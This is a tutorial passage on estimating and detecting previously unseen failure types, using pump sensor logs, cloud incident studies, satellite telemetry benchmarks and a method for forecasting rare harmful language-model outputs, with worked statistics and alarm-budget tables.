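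Language models can propose failures that sound plausible but cannot happen. They may also get the direction of a sensor's shift right but its size wrong. If type F moves sensor 10 by six standard deviations and the model's examples move it by 20, a classifier could put its boundary at about 10 standard deviations and miss nearly every real case. A thousand answers from the same model are not independent, and the failures it produces most often may be the ones people write about most rather than the most common ones in pumps.

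An engineer can try the approach in a hidden-type test before relying on it for an unknown type. To hide type A from the language model, the engineer has to remove the repair notes about type A as well as its records. A company's private logs are better for this test than a public data set, because the language model may already have read about the faults in the public one.

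## Running a detector when new failure types keep appearing

Some failure types will remain uncovered no matter how many faults the pump engineer simulates or causes on purpose. The engineer can use the failure log to estimate roughly how common these types are, but not to learn what they look like.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a suitable estimate at Bletchley Park, where they were working on the German Enigma ciphers. The chance that the next failure is of an unseen type is approximately

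number of types seen exactly once / total number of failures

In the pump data only types D and E have occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 2/100, or 2%.

This works because the next failure has almost the same chance of being a new type as a failure picked at random from the log has of being unlike the other 99. That chance is 2%, because 98 of the 100 logged failures share a type with at least one other, and only the type D and type E failures do not.

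The estimate is rough because it is based on a count of only two. Treating that count as Poisson, the usual model for rare independent events, gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 7% for the true share. If the true share is 2%, the chance that the next 100 failures include at least one of a new type is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. That chance is about 20% at the low end of the range and over 99% at the high end.

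The Chao1 estimate gives a minimum for the number of types. Write f₁ for the number of types seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice. The bias-corrected form is

types seen + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

For the pumps this is 5 + (2 × 1) / (2 × 1) = 6, so there are probably at least six types. The estimate is a minimum because its simpler form, f₁²/(2f₂), equals the expected number of unseen types only if all the rare types are equally common. If some are more common than others, the true number is larger.

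Six is the right number of types if type F is the only one not yet seen. But the log would look much the same if there were also a thousand unseen types that each caused one failure in a million, since together they would cause only 0.1% of failures.

The rule of three applies to a single failure type named in advance. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An engineer who had already read about type F in a manufacturer's letter could conclude that it causes at most about 3% of failures, or three failures in 100,000 records.

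All three calculations must exclude synthetic failures. Balancing by duplication adds no new observations, but it leaves no type that appears just once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls to zero and Chao1 falls to five. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on type F's share of failures at 0.003% instead of 3%.

### When these estimates fail

One wrong diagnosis can change the estimates a great deal:

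| What the crew recorded | Types seen | Types seen once | Good-Turing | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure correctly | 5 | 2 | 2% | 6 |
| One type C failure as a new type | 6 | 3 | 3% | 9 |
| The type E failure as type D | 4 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

Ecologists have the same problem with misidentified species. *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) covers the case in the last row, where an observer mistakes one species seen once for another, so the data show one species seen twice instead of two seen once. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) reports simulations in which doubling the number of species seen once raised the typical error of Chao1 from about 6 species to 264. A method that ignored those species had an error of about 83 either way. A second mechanic should therefore check every failure that is the only one of its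 type.

The estimates also assume that failures occur independently, but real failures often come in bursts. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, studied a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that 93.80% of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. One kind, caused by an invalid customer setting, occurred 11 times in 15 days. When a new fault repeats before anyone fixes it, few types appear exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate is too low.

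Counting each burst once reduces this error. If all five type C failures came from one bad delivery of seals, the pump log has 96 separate episodes and three types seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate then rises to 3.1% and the Chao1 estimate to eight types.

A more basic assumption is that future failures will come from the same mix as past ones. A firmware update can introduce a failure that was impossible before, so the old counts don't include it. The engineer can start a new count after each major change, but collecting another 100 failures may take years.

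The assumption fails when there are adversaries. A fraudster who learns which payments raise an alarm will switch to a method that doesn't, so new types could go from 2% of cases to nearly all of them within a week. Even in a stable system, the log leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and unseen types are probably more common among those than among the logged failures.

### Forecasting a failure that somebody has named

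People can do better than the rule of three for a failure they can define and measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who sends a language model a thousand test requests and gets no harmful answer. The rule of three shows only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such requests would produce a harmful answer, and users will later send far more than a thousand.

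Jones and colleagues use more information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it usually refuses might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They measure this probability for every test request, then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests rises.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

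| Number of requests | Probability for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

The trend is fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood.

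The test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes tested, 72% were that accurate. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests.

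The forecast can only estimate how often a specified behaviour will occur, because it needs a rule for deciding whether an answer counts as harmful, and nobody can write that rule for a behaviour they haven't thought of. A pump engineer could use the same idea to forecast how low the pressure will fall in the worst of the next 10,000 worn seals, but it would not help with type F until somebody had described it.

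Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests resemble the test requests. They did not study users who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

### New causes in cloud services

New causes of failure are common in Microsoft's email service, which delivers about 150 billion messages a day. Chen and colleagues report that 163 of 653 incidents in one year (24.96%) had a new category of root cause. Some were severe, including a type of attack the team had never seen and a configuration error that stopped users from logging in to several services. Engineers had no troubleshooting guide for these incidents and could lose time looking for one.

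This 25% is not a Good-Turing estimate and may not forecast the following year well. If a failure counts as new when its category first appears in the log, the share of new failures is bound to be high at the start. Five of the 100 pump failures were the first of their type, so 5% were new by that measure, but the estimated chance that the next failure will be a new type is only 2%.

Chen and colleagues built RCACopilot to help identify both known and new causes of incidents. An alert starts a prepared routine that collects logs and measurements. The language model GPT-4 summarises them and compares the summary with five similar past incidents from different categories. It then picks the incident most likely to share the cause, or selects "Unseen incident" and proposes a name for the new category. Engineers review the result.

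On the quarter of incidents held back for testing, RCACopilot had an F1 score of 0.766 when every incident counted equally and 0.533 when every category did. The gap suggests it was much worse at the rarer causes. For new causes, the researchers describe one success but give no recall figure. The system labelled an incident "I/O Bottleneck", and engineers later traced it to a full disk. The researchers also point out that RCACopilot can do nothing about an incident that the monitors miss.

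Newer collections of incidents are larger but do not replace the 25% figure. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems, including Google Cloud, GitHub and Azure, and lists 911 root causes. This is probably the number of reports that state a cause, not the number of different causes. If every cause counted as a separate type, nearly every type would have occurred only once and the Good-Turing estimate would be close to 100%. An engineer has to decide how broad a type is before counting, for example by putting two failures in the same type if the same repair fixes both.

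The way researchers select incidents can also hide new causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) leaves out open incidents, and its detailed analysis includes only those whose cause is fully explained. That is sensible for a study of causes, but unexplained incidents are probably the most likely to have new causes.

### Rare but harmless events on spacecraft

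Spacecraft operators have a different problem because many unusual readings are planned. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) published records from two satellites in which engineers had labelled every unusual event. Many of these events are "rare nominal events", such as manoeuvres, resets and calibrations.

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
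|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Monitored channels | 58 | 47 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |

A reset is a rare nominal event if the operators sent a command for it, and an anomaly if it happened by itself. The readings may be identical in both cases, so a detector needs the list of commands to tell them apart.

Kotowski and colleagues trained each detector on the first half of a mission and tested it on the second. Their precision includes a penalty for the share of normal time that a detector flags, because otherwise a detector could flag the whole mission as one long event and get a perfect score. These are the detectors with the best overall scores, with both kinds of event counted as correct detections:

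| Mission and channels | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Forecasting network | 0.999 | 0.424 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Forecasting network | 0.050 | 0.870 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Five-standard-deviation rule | 0.203 | 0.972 |

Precision fell sharply when the detectors monitored every channel, because each extra channel is another source of false alarms. The researchers chose the forecasting network's threshold by hand after looking at both missions' training data, and they warn that it may not suit other missions.

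The high recall on Mission 2 comes mostly from detecting planned events. The mission's test half contained only nine real anomalies, and no detector could accurately distinguish them from the many rare nominal events. Operators ranked avoiding false alarms above everything else in the benchmark, because each one takes time to investigate and too many make people stop using the system.

Two follow-ups from 2026 report better scores, but neither gives separate scores for old and new kinds of event. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry in a public competition based on Mission 1. The detector looks for short patterns cut from known anomalies. It ranked first on the public part of the test data, with an F0.5 score of 0.931, and third on the hidden part, with 0.853. F0.5 combines precision and recall,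 giving more weight to precision.

The competition also counted planned events as correct detections. Entrants could easily choose the wrong version of their detector, because they couldn't know its score on the hidden part until the competition ended. One entrant had another version that scored only 0.856 on the public part but 0.900 on the hidden part.

*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks trained on labelled events with two detectors that use no labels. With all channels, the best network had an F0.5 of 0.78 on Mission 1 but 0.28 on Mission 2, where about three quarters of its alarms were false. The detectors without labels scored below 0.08 on both missions.

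That comparison is doubtful. The best network has a reported accuracy of 0.98 on Mission 1, but applying the paper's formula to the network's precision and recall gives about 0.56. The researchers may have scored the networks on individual moments and the other detectors on whole events. The difference between the two missions is easier to trust because it is measured on the same networks, which did much worse on the second.

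*Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) uses the same records to develop detectors for small computers. A detector on board the spacecraft could raise an alarm before the data reach the ground, but it would have the same difficulty with planned events.

### Two detectors and an alarm budget

For the pumps, a workable arrangement uses one detector for seen types and another for everything else:

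1. Train a classifier on the normal records and the recorded failures, and set its threshold from the costs of a miss and a false alarm.
2. Train a novelty detector on all the normal records and none of the failures, and set its threshold on normal records held back from training.
3. Decide how many inspections the crew can make, and reserve some of them for novelty alarms.
4. Send each alarm to a person, with the suspected type if the classifier raised it and the most unusual sensors if the novelty detector did.
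5. Record what the inspection found.
6. Retrain both detectors, test them on a later period and put them into use if they pass.

The two scores should stay separate. The classifier will give a type F pump a low score, and averaging that with a high novelty score could prevent an alarm.

The Good-Turing estimate helps decide how many novelty alarms to allow. At an estimate of 2%, about two of the next 100 failures will be of unseen types, and at the top of the range, about seven will be. The table is based on the sphere detector described earlier and on the assumption that every unseen failure is as easy to detect as type F. Each missed failure counts as much as 200 false alarms.

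| False positive rate | False alarms per 99,900 normal records | Recall on type F | Total cost, 2 unseen failures | Total cost, 7 unseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 98% | 1,007 | 1,027 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 91% | 136 | 226 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 79% | 94 | 304 |

A false positive rate of 1% is far too expensive in both cases. Choosing between 10 and 100 false alarms is harder, because it depends on whether two or seven unseen failures are coming, and we can't tell which from such a short log. There is still a case for allowing 100, because the first failure of a new type that the crew catches also gives the engineer a label, which makes the next one easier to find. The table doesn't include that benefit.

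A stricter threshold reduces recall more for less visible failures. If a failure moves one sensor by four standard deviations instead of six, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts recall from 58% to about 32%.

If novelty alarms suddenly exceed the budget, the engineer should look for the cause before raising the threshold. It could be a hot summer or a new lubricant, but it could also be a new fault spreading through the fleet, which a threshold that rises automatically would hide.

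### Turning inspections into labels

An inspection can have four results: a known failure type, a new failure type, a harmless new state or no explanation. The last one needs its own label. If the crew had to choose between "failure" and "normal", they would probably log an early, unexplained type F failure as normal operation, and the novelty detector would then learn to accept it.

A pump can enter new but harmless states, much as a satellite does during planned manoeuvres. Kotowski and colleagues propose that the first alarm on a new kind of harmless event should not count against the detector, because it had no information about such events. Once an operator marks the event as harmless, every later alarm on the same kind counts as false. Most current detectors cannot learn from a single correction, so the engineer may have to list exceptions by hand. Each exception should be narrow. For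 example, "ignore low pressure during the annual test" is safer than "ignore low pressure".

New failures also need a quick response. In the Microsoft data, most repeats came within 20 days, so a detector retrained every three months would miss most of them. RCACopilot deals with this by searching past incidents and favouring recent ones. Its similarity score shrinks by about a quarter for each day between two incidents, so a match from ten days ago counts about 5% as much as an equally close match from today.

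On the day of the first type F failure, the pump engineer can similarly add a rule that flags any pump whose sensor 10 reads far outside its normal range. If the crew has found the faulty connector by then, the engineer can also simulate the fault or cause it on a test pump to get more examples for the classifier.

Retraining can also make a detector worse at catching failures it used to catch. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, training on one kind of anomaly sharply reduced recall on others, so the engineer should test the new classifier on every old failure type before replacing the previous classifier.

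All of these labels come from pumps that raised an alarm. The engineer might inspect some unflagged pumps at random to find failures that both detectors miss. But if 300 random inspections find nothing, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of unflagged records could still be failures, ten times the base rate. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 inspections. Repair records and customer complaints are a much cheaper way to find missed failures, though they usually arrive after the damage.

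### Testing on later periods

Splitting the records at random into training and test data makes a detector look better than it will be in use. If a fault occurs 11 times in 15 days, some of those failures will land in the training data and others in the test data, so the detector only has to recognise a fault it has already seen. Splitting by date keeps such a burst entirely in one set, unless it straddles the split date.

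For the satellites, Kotowski and colleagues used the last three months of the training half to choose settings, and the whole second half for the test. They also trained detectors on shorter periods at the start of each mission, to find out how soon a new satellite could have a reliable one. A pump engineer with three years of records could do this in stages:

1. Train on the first year, choose thresholds on the next three months, and test on the three months after that.
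2. Move every boundary forward by three months, retrain and test again.
3. Continue to the end of the records without changing any threshold after seeing its test results.

The training data for each stage should contain only the labels that existed at the time. If the crew took two months to work out why a pump had failed, that diagnosis should not enter the training data until two months after the failure.

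A single recall figure would hide the most important result. Suppose a later period of pump records contains 100 failures, including two of type F and one of another new type, G, with these invented results:

| Type | Failures in training data | Failures in later period | Found by classifier | Found only by novelty detector | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 33 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
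| C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Overall recall is 95%, but average recall across the six failure types that occurred is only 62%. The classifier found none of the three failures of new types, and the novelty detector found two. With only three cases, the 95% interval for recall on new types runs from about 21% to 94%, so the engineer should publish the counts as well as the percentages. The engineer should also break down false alarms by detector and operating state, because 50 false alarms that all come from start-ups are easier to fix than 50 unrelated ones.

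A test by date includes whatever failure types actually appeared later, while a hidden-type test removes a known type on purpose. The test by date is more realistic but often relies on only a handful of failures, so both are worth running.

The engineer can also use the later period to check the Good-Turing estimate. Based on the first 100 pump failures, it forecast that about 2% of the next failures would be of new types. Three of the next 100 were, which is well within the expected range. If 20 had been, the engineer would have good reason to think that the pumps, or the way people use them, had changed.
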